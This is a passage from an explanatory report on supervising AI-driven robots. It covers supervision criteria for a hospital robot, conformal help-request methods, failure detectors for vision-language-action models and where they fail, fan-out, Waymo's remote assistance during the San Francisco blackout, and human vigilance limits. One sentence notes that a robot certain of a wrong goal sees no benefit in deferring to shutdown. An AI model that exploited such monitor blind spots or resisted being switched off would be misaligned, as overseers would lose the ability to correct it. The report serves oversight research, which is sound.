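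The hospital can use testing to estimate how large p might be. If a robot completes n independent trials without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 lifts without a dangerous error, for example, the true rate could still be one in a hundred. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble the real work. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, cites evaluations in which vision-language-action models succeeded up to 80–90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 30–60% of the time on new ones. A robot's good record with laundry is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe with patients.

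The remaining factor, s, depends on how much time the supervisor has and whether they know enough to judge. A nurse with five minutes to approve a drug can check the prescription, but nobody can reliably catch a patient who slips from the robot's arms in half a second. Jiang and colleagues note that novices may not understand a robot's internal state or what it can do, that even experts don't always choose the best moment or method, and that human help has sometimes made things worse. The supervisor also has to understand the task. In the hospital, the technician knows the robot and the nurse knows the patient, so neither may be able to judge a lift alone.

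Because the three factors multiply, supervision achieves little when any one of them is close to zero. If p or H is tiny, supervising the task wastes some of the technician's attention. A large H with a tiny s is dangerous, because the supervisor's presence reassures everyone but does little to protect the patient. In that case, the hospital should raise s, for instance by slowing the task down or moving the supervisor to the bedside, or else not give the robot the task. It can also reduce p by confining the robot to certain tasks and areas, as European machinery law requires for some machines.

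### Five tasks for one hospital robot

Suppose the hospital replaces its delivery cart with a two-armed wheeled robot. The table applies the criteria to five of the robot's tasks. The ratings are illustrative and assume the robot has done a lot of carrying but has rarely handled people.

| Task | Plausible harm | Time to intervene | Testing so far | Who can judge | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
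| Carrying linen through a service corridor at night | Minor and reversible | Minutes | Extensive | Technician | No live watching; the robot reports when it is stuck, and the technician reviews the log |
| Carrying meals through a public corridor | A fall, perhaps with permanent injury | About two seconds | Extensive | Technician, through a camera | Automatic limits on speed and force; a technician on the loop for blockages |
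| Clearing a bedside table | Loss of a hearing aid or a letter; sometimes irreversible | Seconds to minutes | Limited, as every table differs | Patient or nurse | The robot asks before it throws away anything doubtful |
| Handing over a controlled drug | Possibly fatal and irreversible | As long as the nurse needs | Extensive for the drawer, limited for identifying patients | Nurse | A nurse in the loop for every dose |
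| Lifting a patient | Fracture or death; irreversible | Under a second after a slip | Limited | Nurse who knows the patient and has trained with the robot | The nurse stays at the bedside, approves each stage of a slow lift and can intervene; until tests support this, staff do the lifting |

A mistake with either the drug or the lift could kill the patient, but the two tasks need different supervision. The drug isn't given until the nurse has finished checking, so one approval can prevent the error. The danger in the lift begins after the nurse approves it, so the nurse has to approve it in stages, and the robot has to move slowly enough for the nurse to react.

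Judging by severity alone would also be wrong for the corridor and the bedside table. A collision in the corridor could be worse than a lost letter, but a person watching a camera would struggle to prevent it. The bedside table needs a person even though the harm is smaller, because the patient may be the only one who knows whether a scrap of paper is rubbish.

The ratings will go out of date. Thousands of successful lifts would justify less supervision, while a new ward or a retrained model might justify more. Conditions also vary within a single row of the table. Carrying linen through the service corridor is usually easy, but not when a pipe has burst. The table can't list every such exception, so the robot has to recognise some of them itself.

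### Conformal prediction

The simplest way to decide when a robot should call for help is a fixed rule. Jiang and colleagues used one as a baseline for robots that explore tunnels. The robot called for help if it moved less than 4 centimetres over more than 12 seconds, or if it explored no new area for 10 seconds. The rule is easy to understand, but in a hospital it would treat a robot waiting for a lift as stuck, and it would miss a robot carrying the wrong patient's medicine as long as it kept moving into new areas.

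Another approach uses the robot's own uncertainty. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a system called KnowNo, which applied a statistical method known as conformal prediction to robots that plan in language. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

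1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then treats the list as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
2. Before the robot goes into use, engineers collect calibration examples, which are situations where they know the right option. They record the score that the model gives to the right option in each.
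3. They choose a threshold that the right option reaches in a large enough share of the examples.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the engineers want the right option to survive at least 80% of the time, and they have nine calibration examples. The scores of the right options, from highest to lowest, are:

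0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

With N examples and a permitted failure rate of ε, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, both meet the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.86 and the metal bowl 0.12, only the plastic bowl meets it, and the robot uses that bowl without asking.

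The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the right option in the new situation alongside the scores from the nine examples. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It misses the threshold only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10, so the robot keeps the right option at least 80% of the time. If the person always picks the right option when asked, and the robot can carry it out, the robot also succeeds at least 80% of the time.

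This argument does not require the model's scores to be accurate. A poor model gives low scores to many right options, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with the language model GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained. KnowNo still reached the target success rate but needed more human help.

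A stricter target has the same effect. At 90%, k is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.10, so the robot would ask about the bowls even when the scores were 0.86 and 0.12. At 95%, k is 10, but there is no tenth example, so the robot would have to ask every time. The engineers would need at least 19 examples before the robot could act alone at a 95% target.

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about four hours to label for tasks with several steps. The basic guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn, so they tightened the threshold until they could be 99% confident that the guarantee held for the set they had. In a task with several steps, each action affects the situations that follow, so they treated the whole sequence as one example and used its lowest score.

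A robot arm then sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, the robot chose the right plan 76% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time, compared with 41% and 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so a robot can meet its target and still need someone nearby almost all the time. A simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

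The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the movement of the arm, which explains the small gap between planning and completion. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, calibration on the text cannot correct the omission.

An average success rate can also hide where the failures occur. A robot could meet a 95% target by succeeding in every ordinary delivery, which is 90% of its work, while failing half the time in the remaining 10%, even if those are the tasks that involve patients. KnowNo also counts a bowl in the wrong place and a metal bowl in the microwave as one failure each. The hospital would therefore need separate examples and stricter targets for its dangerous tasks, and would have to identify those tasks with criteria like those in the table.

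### Detecting failure in vision-language-action models

KnowNo needs a short list of options, but a vision-language-action model produces a long stream of motor commands. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) points out that the model's errors often build up gradually. A gripper may drift a little further from a cup with each movement, without any single movement being the mistake. Researchers have therefore trained small additional networks to monitor the main model for signs of trouble.

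Karli and colleagues worked with π0-FAST, a model that writes its movements as a sequence of coded units called tokens and assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each point. Their network reads four measures of uncertainty for every token and predicts whether the robot needs help at that step. They compared it with a conformal threshold on a single summary of the uncertainty, using 160 runs of a robot arm in a toy kitchen:

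| Result on familiar tasks | Trained network | Conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Steps classified correctly | 89% | 48% |
| Steps needing help that the method caught | 78% | 82% |
| Requests for help that were warranted | 80% | 32% |

Karli and colleagues set the conformal threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. It missed 18%, but two-thirds of its requests for help were unnecessary. The trained network caught slightly fewer of those steps but made far better use of the supervisor's time.

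How often and how early the network asked for help depended on how people labelled its training data. When an expert had labelled every step, it asked about seven times in each failed run and 0.7 times in each successful one. When the labels recorded only whether each run succeeded, it asked an average of 1.6 times in failed runs and 0.1 times in successful ones. Its first request in a failed run also came later, at about the eighth step instead of between the fifth and sixth. Early, frequent requests would suit a robot handling patients. A robot carrying linen could use the version that asks less often, which also takes much less work to train because nobody has to judge each step.

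*SAFE* uses a different signal, the numbers inside the main model just before it produces a movement. When the researchers plotted these numbers, failing runs from different tasks fell into the same region. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the numbers into a failure score. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the detector averaged 78 on ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50, and the best earlier method averaged 74.

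The detector in *SAFE* also uses conformal prediction to set its threshold, but calibrates it on successful runs, so its guarantee differs from KnowNo's. At a setting of 10%, the detector should raise a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many failures it misses. KnowNo's guarantee limits failures, but not how often the robot asks for help. A hospital told that a robot's alarms have a "statistical guarantee" should therefore find out which kind of error the guarantee limits.

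A detector also has to raise the alarm in time. *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed training run as a failure, including the opening moments when the robot is still doing well. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead marked, frame by frame, where the trouble began. To save labour, they first trained their detector on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as frozen or erratic movements, and used the detailed labels for only 15% of the training runs. With the model π0 on unseen tasks, their detector scored 82 at telling failed runs from successful ones, against 68 for a comparable version of the *SAFE* detector. At classifying individual moments, it scored 91 against 77. At its most accurate setting, its alarms came on average shortly before the failure began.

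The improvement didn't carry over to every model. With OpenVLA, the two versions of the *FailureSpot* detector scored 50 and 56 on whole runs, which is close to guessing, and the *SAFE* detectors did little better. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA predicts one movement at a time, so the detector can't compare overlapping plans. The models also failed in different ways. π0 tended to repeat unsuccessful grasps, π0-FAST swung its arm too widely, and OpenVLA often stopped making progress. If a manufacturer replaces a robot's main model, good results with the old model are weak evidence that the failure detector will work with the new one.

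Many detectors need examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining two signals. The first is how far the model's internal state is from the states it had on its training data. The second is how much the model's successive plans differ. Many models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so if the plans keep differing for the same moments, the robot is probably failing. The two checks add only 1–2% to the time the model takes to choose its movements. In tests with two models on six real tasks, the combined detector's score for precision and recall, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. That is good enough to be useful on most of the tasks, but the score depends heavily on the task and the model.

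### From detecting trouble to asking for help

A supervisor cares more about whether the robot finishes the job than about its individual movements. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate requests for help directly on whole tasks. A small network estimates how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks for help and an expert supplies the movement.

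To choose the threshold, the researchers test many candidates by having the robot perform a set of calibration tasks with each one, with an expert on call, and counting the failures. A candidate passes only if a robot whose true failure rate was at the permitted limit would be very unlikely to fail so few times. Of the candidates that pass, the researchers choose the one with the fewest requests for help.

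To pass the test, a candidate threshold must produce far fewer failures than the permitted rate allows. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 10%, there are ten candidates with 100 tasks each, and the researchers accept a 5% risk of passing any bad candidate. They divide that risk equally among the ten, which leaves 0.5% for each. A robot that truly fails 10% of the time would have two or fewer failures in 100 tasks with a probability of about 0.2%, and three or fewer with a probability of about 0.8%. A candidate therefore passes with two failures but not with three. Each candidate needs its own 100 runs, 1,000 in total, because changing the threshold changes when the expert steps in and everything that happens afterward.

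In simulation, this method raised average task success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the system that Liu and colleagues built it on. Some of the gain comes from the expert, who carries out the hardest movements. The method met its success target in most but not all settings.

These methods all assume that human help is good, but Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to ask for help when it is likely to be useful. They used data from 134 simulated missions in which people could guide a stuck robot by setting points for it to drive to. The software learns to estimate how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would improve its performance. A request earns a reward if the help leads the robot to explore new ground and a penalty if it doesn't. In a study with a physical robot, the learned policy led to better exploration than a fixed rule, and participants reported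 a lower workload. Novices did better with the learned policy, and experts did no worse.

This policy could ask a novice and an expert different questions at different times, which suits a hospital where the supervisor changes with each shift. However, it measures help by the area explored. A hospital robot trained on a similar measure, such as deliveries completed, would not learn to ask before a fast but dangerous delivery. Its designers would have to include injuries and near misses in the reward, but these are so rare that 134 missions might not include any.

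### Unfamiliar settings and confident errors

Conformal guarantees hold only if new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples. A hospital breaks this condition if it calibrates its robot in one ward and then uses it in another. When Karli and colleagues moved objects around and introduced new ones, all their methods performed worse. The conformal threshold still caught most of the steps that needed help, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was close to chance.

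*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and its maximum is 1. With π0 controlling the arm, the detector scored 0.41. An alarm that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, the detector scored 0.75 and the constant alarm would have scored 0.77. These scores are averages over nine threshold settings, so a well-chosen threshold might do better, but the hospital would have to choose it before knowing what the new setting was like.

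To prepare the detector for change, Rajaprakash and colleagues added distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration runs. This raised the score with π0-FAST to 0.81. With π0, the best version reached only 0.58, still below the score of an alarm that never stops. Such an alarm is useless to a supervisor, but the comparison shows that the detectors provided little information about π0 in an unfamiliar setting. They acknowledge that other kinds of changes may still defeat the detector.

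Confident errors are harder to detect because the warning signs are missing. Seligmann and colleagues say their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, since its internal state looks familiar and its successive plans agree. They warn against relying on such a detector alone around people. Calibration gives some protection if the calibration examples include the same confident errors, because those errors lower the threshold and the robot then asks for help more often. It can't protect against an error that nobody has seen before. The off-switch game has the same weakness, since a robot that is certain of a wrong goal calculates no benefit from waiting for a person.

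Even when a robot is right to ask for help, asking is useful only if the robot can wait safely for the answer. A robot carrying linen can stop in the corridor for ten minutes, and may have to if several robots ask at once. A robot lifting a patient out of bed can't wait that long if it becomes uncertain halfway through, so it needs to ask before the lift begins, when it has the least information about how the lift will go.

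These weaknesses suggest that the robot's requests for help should add to the supervision the hospital has assigned, never replace it. The robot should call the technician if its confidence about a linen delivery is low, even though the table requires no live supervision for that task. During a lift, the nurse should stay at the bedside even when the robot's confidence is high.

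## How many robots one person can supervise

A technician can help only one robot at a time, so every request for help limits how many robots the hospital can run with the same staff. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling. A simple formula estimates fan-out from two measurements, but it assumes that robots never need help at the same time. When a whole fleet needs help at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did in San Francisco in December 2025, even a large staff can fall behind.

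### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from how long a person can ignore a robot. A robot left alone tends to perform worse over time, for instance because it drifts off course or stops at an obstacle. Its neglect time (NT) is how long its performance takes to fall below the lowest level its users will accept. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to work out what is wrong and give new instructions.

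Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. The person is fully occupied when these fractions add up to 1, which happens when the number of robots reaches

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a hospital robot works acceptably alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of a technician's help. It takes up a tenth of the technician's time, so the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The technician spends a minute on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

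The hospital could raise the figure to 19 by either doubling neglect time or halving interaction time. However, Olsen and Goodrich warn that changing one can affect the other. A robot that took its instructions in formal logic might work alone for longer, but writing the instructions could take up all the time saved. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. That raises fan-out without getting any more work done.

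Robots are more useful when they do chores that used to need a person, such as resetting the scene between practice attempts. *Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that practises a difficult task and then reverses it to reset the scene. An operator has to restore the scene only when the reset fails.

### Experiments with simulated robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people race to search mazes with 18 simulated robots. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off and kept trying, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles within their sensor range.

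| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, so a figure measured in an empty service corridor won't apply on a crowded ward. A smaller display, which made people scroll around the denser maze, reduced fan-out for the planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

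These robots could not crash, so neglecting one only wasted time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, added a penalty for neglect. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze that "blew up" after eight minutes, destroying any robot still inside. The number of objects collected rose with the number of robots up to six, then levelled off. But people with six or eight robots lost more robots than people with two or four, and were worse at choosing which robot to help next.

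Crandall and Cummings found that the best team size was between four and six robots when losing a robot counted the same as one object. That scoring weighs successes and failures equally. A hospital would care much more about an injured visitor than about a late delivery, so it should assign fewer robots to each person.

In the experiment, measured neglect time also depended on how many robots each person supervised. People with only two robots kept making small corrections, which shortened the neglect periods, while people with eight left each robot alone for longer. The formula therefore gave a higher fan-out when the measurements came from larger robot teams. A hospital that measured neglect time with two robots per technician could not safely use the result to predict what would happen with ten.

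### Why queues lower the figure

The figure of ten assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. In practice, two may need help in the same minute while none needs it in the next. One of the two then has to wait, and the technician can't use the idle minute to catch up in advance. A revised formula, which Crandall and Cummings tested, adds the average waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

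The table applies it to the hospital robots, assuming that they need help at random and independently of each other. Neglect times still average 9 minutes and interaction times 1 minute, but individual times vary widely, following exponential distributions.

| Robots | Share of time the technician is busy | Average wait for help | Fan-out from the revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds | 7.6 |
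| 6 | 56% | 43 seconds | 6.2 |
| 8 | 71% | 75 seconds | 5.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 4.0 |

With ten robots, the average wait is so long that the revised formula gives a fan-out of only four. With four robots, it gives more than seven, so the technician could take on more. The fan-out equals the number of robots at about six, when the technician is still idle over 40% of the time. That idle time keeps waits short, so filling it with more robots would lengthen the waits.

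A robot may also wait because its operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one person controlling several drones. Including waiting times lowered by up to 67% the number of drones they predicted one person could control, mainly because of delays when the operator had lost track of what was happening. The reduction was still 36% when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions.

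Robots that ask for help save the operator some of this searching, but their false alarms take up time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the usual fan-out measure doesn't count false alarms. If two-thirds of the hospital robots' requests were unnecessary, as with one detector that Karli and colleagues tested, each robot would interrupt the technician after every 3 minutes of work instead of every 9. If each false alarm also took a minute to check, fan-out would fall from 10 to 4, before counting time spent in the queue.

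Sharing one person among several robots can still be worthwhile. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they moved objects through clutter. With a limit of five minutes per scene, 20 scenes would take at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with 100 minutes if the person guided one robot at a time. However, planning took slightly longer, the success rate was lower, and the system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person.

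### Commanding robots in groups

A person can supervise far more robots by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied commanders of a military swarm during field exercises. The commander selected a "play", as a quarterback does, and made minor adjustments instead of driving individual vehicles, according to Oregon State University, where Adams works. The last exercise used more than 100 vehicles. According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

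A ratio of 100 robots to one supervisor can leave out other people who help run the robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm whose human team had five roles. The commander did not control the swarm directly. An operator turned the mission plan into tactics, an engineer monitored the vehicles and their communications, and others managed and supported the swarm in the field.

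Group commands also suit a hospital less well, because its robots are usually on separate errands. Even robots designed to work without help may need individual attention. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in an underground robotics contest that allowed one human supervisor. The team planned for very little human involvement, but at its first field event the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes misreported an object's type or location. The team then added a joystick and a way to send a robot to a chosen point. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew.

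### Waymo's remote assistance agents

Robotaxis are the best documented large fleets of AI-powered robots. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for the company's 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some vehicles are always charging or under repair, so the number of cars on the road per agent must be lower.

One agent can serve so many cars because the agents do not watch them. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question to a shared pool of agents. One of them answers, and the software determines whether to use the answer. If the software doesn't detect a problem, no agent is watching to catch it, so the figure of 43 is not comparable with the fan-out of a technician who is expected to spot errors.

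Waymo won't say how often its cars ask for help, but its other figures set an upper limit on how much help they get. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, the company has 11,760 hours of agent time a week for over 400,000 rides. That is at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for requests. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers.

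If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, one agent can clear 120 requests an hour, and the pool's 70 agents can clear 8,400, or 2.8 per vehicle. (The 30 seconds is an assumption, as Waymo says only that the average response arrives within "a matter of seconds".) Above that rate, the pool is overloaded. If 10,000 requests arrive each hour, the queue grows by 1,600 an hour, so a new request waits about 11 minutes after one hour and about 23 minutes after two. If demand then falls to 6,000 an hour, the agents need another 80 minutes to clear the backlog.

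Below that limit, a shared pool works much better than giving each agent a fixed set of cars. Suppose requests arrive at random, handling times vary, and agents are busy 80% of the time. A car that could call only one agent would wait two minutes on average. With a pool of 70, some agent is nearly always free, and the average wait is well under a second. But this works only if the cars get into difficulty independently. When one event affects hundreds of cars, all the agents become busy at once.

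### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked. The agents fell behind, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets.

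Fortune reported that some cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them. A Mission District resident counted five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his home. Waymo suspended service that evening, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

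Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays. Even if all 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, 70 agents could have answered them in 50 minutes. This suggests that the total number was manageable and that the delays came from too many requests arriving at once or from requests that took much longer than usual. Stalled cars could also have lengthened the queue by blocking other cars, which then needed help.

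Soon afterwards, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, similarly speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone would. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may help a car at the back of a jam, which still can't move until somebody frees the one at the front. Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost contact with the agents or rejected their advice, but Waymo's later explanation supports the idea that requests were waiting in a queue.

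Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and training for first responders. Fewer requests would shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks. Whether this makes the cars safer depends on how often an agent would have stopped a dangerous crossing, and Waymo has not published that figure.

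Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and warned that after an earthquake thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

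Koopman's criticism is more general, because a rule for withdrawing cars when the queue gets too long would work whatever the cause, while information about power cuts helps only with power cuts. The hospital needs such a rule too, since every robot waiting for a lift may call the same technician if all the lifts fail together.

### Seven companies compared

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says all seven refused to disclose how often these staff step in. Only Waymo said how many were on duty. The table draws on the report and the companies' letters, including Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

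| Company | Where remote staff work | Qualifications | One-way signal delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | US driving licence; five years' driving history | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US licence; experience of remote operations | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability; about 60 days' training | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
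| Nuro | United States | US licence; clean driving record | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US licence for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Local licence; certification for each type of request | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | US licence; background check | Worst case 333 |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence, although Waymo trains them in local American road rules. The senator's office considers this a safety risk. Shifts last 12 hours at Aurora and less than eight at May Mobility, where staff also take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

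The companies also differ in what their staff can do. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo's specialist team can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never done so outside training. Staff at the other five companies can only give advice or approval.

The report emphasizes signal delay and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, in which the car keeps control while it waits. The senator had also asked how long a car waits before a person begins to help, including in the worst case, but the companies mostly gave only the signal delay. In the illustration above, a car waits 11 minutes after an hour of overload, more than 2,000 times as long as a signal takes to arrive from the Philippines.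 Worst-case waits would therefore have been more informative than differences of a tenth of a second in signal delay.

To guard against a queue of requests, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is the kind of limit Koopman wanted.

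### Larger fleets and new rules

Waymo's fleet has grown since it published its staffing figure. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, although Waymo keeps exact numbers secret (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Keeping one agent for every 43 vehicles would take 93 to 105 agents, and about five times as many after the planned expansion. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per vehicle because, it says, requests per mile have been falling. But new cities also bring new problems, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they have no script for.

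The senator's office found no federal standard for remote assistance, and governments are taking different approaches. Texas is introducing licences and requiring emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). Minneapolis has considered requiring a human behind the wheel of every Waymo, which would limit each person to one car. *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the city was motivated more by protecting drivers' jobs than by safety. Federal regulators are moving to allow robotaxis without steering wheels (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

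A fixed ratio of cars to staff would be easy for regulators to check, but it would require more staff than needed on a quiet night and might still provide too few in a blackout. Regulators could instead require each company to show how long its cars would wait for help if, say, a third of a city's traffic lights failed, and how long the queue would have to get before it started taking cars off the road.

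## What human supervisors miss

A company can have enough staff to answer every request for help and still have accidents if those staff overlook or misjudge a robot's errors. Rules that call for a human supervisor usually assume that this person will notice errors in time to prevent harm. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption since the 1940s, with mostly discouraging results.

### Attention during long watches

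In 1943, the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Observers watched a clock hand move in steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. During a two-hour watch, they detected far fewer double jumps after the first half hour, and the decline then continued more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* reports that most of it occurs in the first 15 minutes, and *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in half an hour of monotonous work.

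Researchers disagree about whether tired supervisors become worse at telling faults from normal operation or demand stronger evidence before reporting them. Suppose a robot's faults look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than its normal movements. A technician who reports everything above the midpoint between the two averages catches 84% of the faults and raises a false alarm for 16% of normal movements. If the technician's threshold rises by one standard deviation, false alarms fall to 2%, but the technician misses half the faults despite being able to tell them from normal movements as well as before.

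In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that recent work has challenged the idea that people lose the ability to tell the difference. Some may stop looking for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which a higher threshold and lapses of attention were the only reliable predictors of the decline. If a hospital's technicians see faults but hesitate, it can assure them that nobody will blame them for a needless stop, but that won't help technicians who have looked away.

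People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly larger disk in rows of six. The larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the condition, and people detected it more reliably when it was common. A robot that makes a mistake in 1% of its movements is below that range.

### The ironies of automation

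In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automated plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate, including taking over in an emergency. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill, yet an emergency may demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

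Supervisors quickly lose practice as robots become more reliable. With eight robots that each work for 9 minutes and then need a minute's help, the hospital's technician solves about 43 problems an hour. If engineers made the robots a thousand times more reliable, the technician would see one problem about every 19 hours, less than one in every two shifts. That problem would probably also be unusual, since the engineers would have fixed the familiar ones.

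*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested part of Bainbridge's argument on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Pilots who seldom flew by hand could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but the result is worrying for robot supervisors, whose work is mostly this sort of thinking.

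### Over-trust

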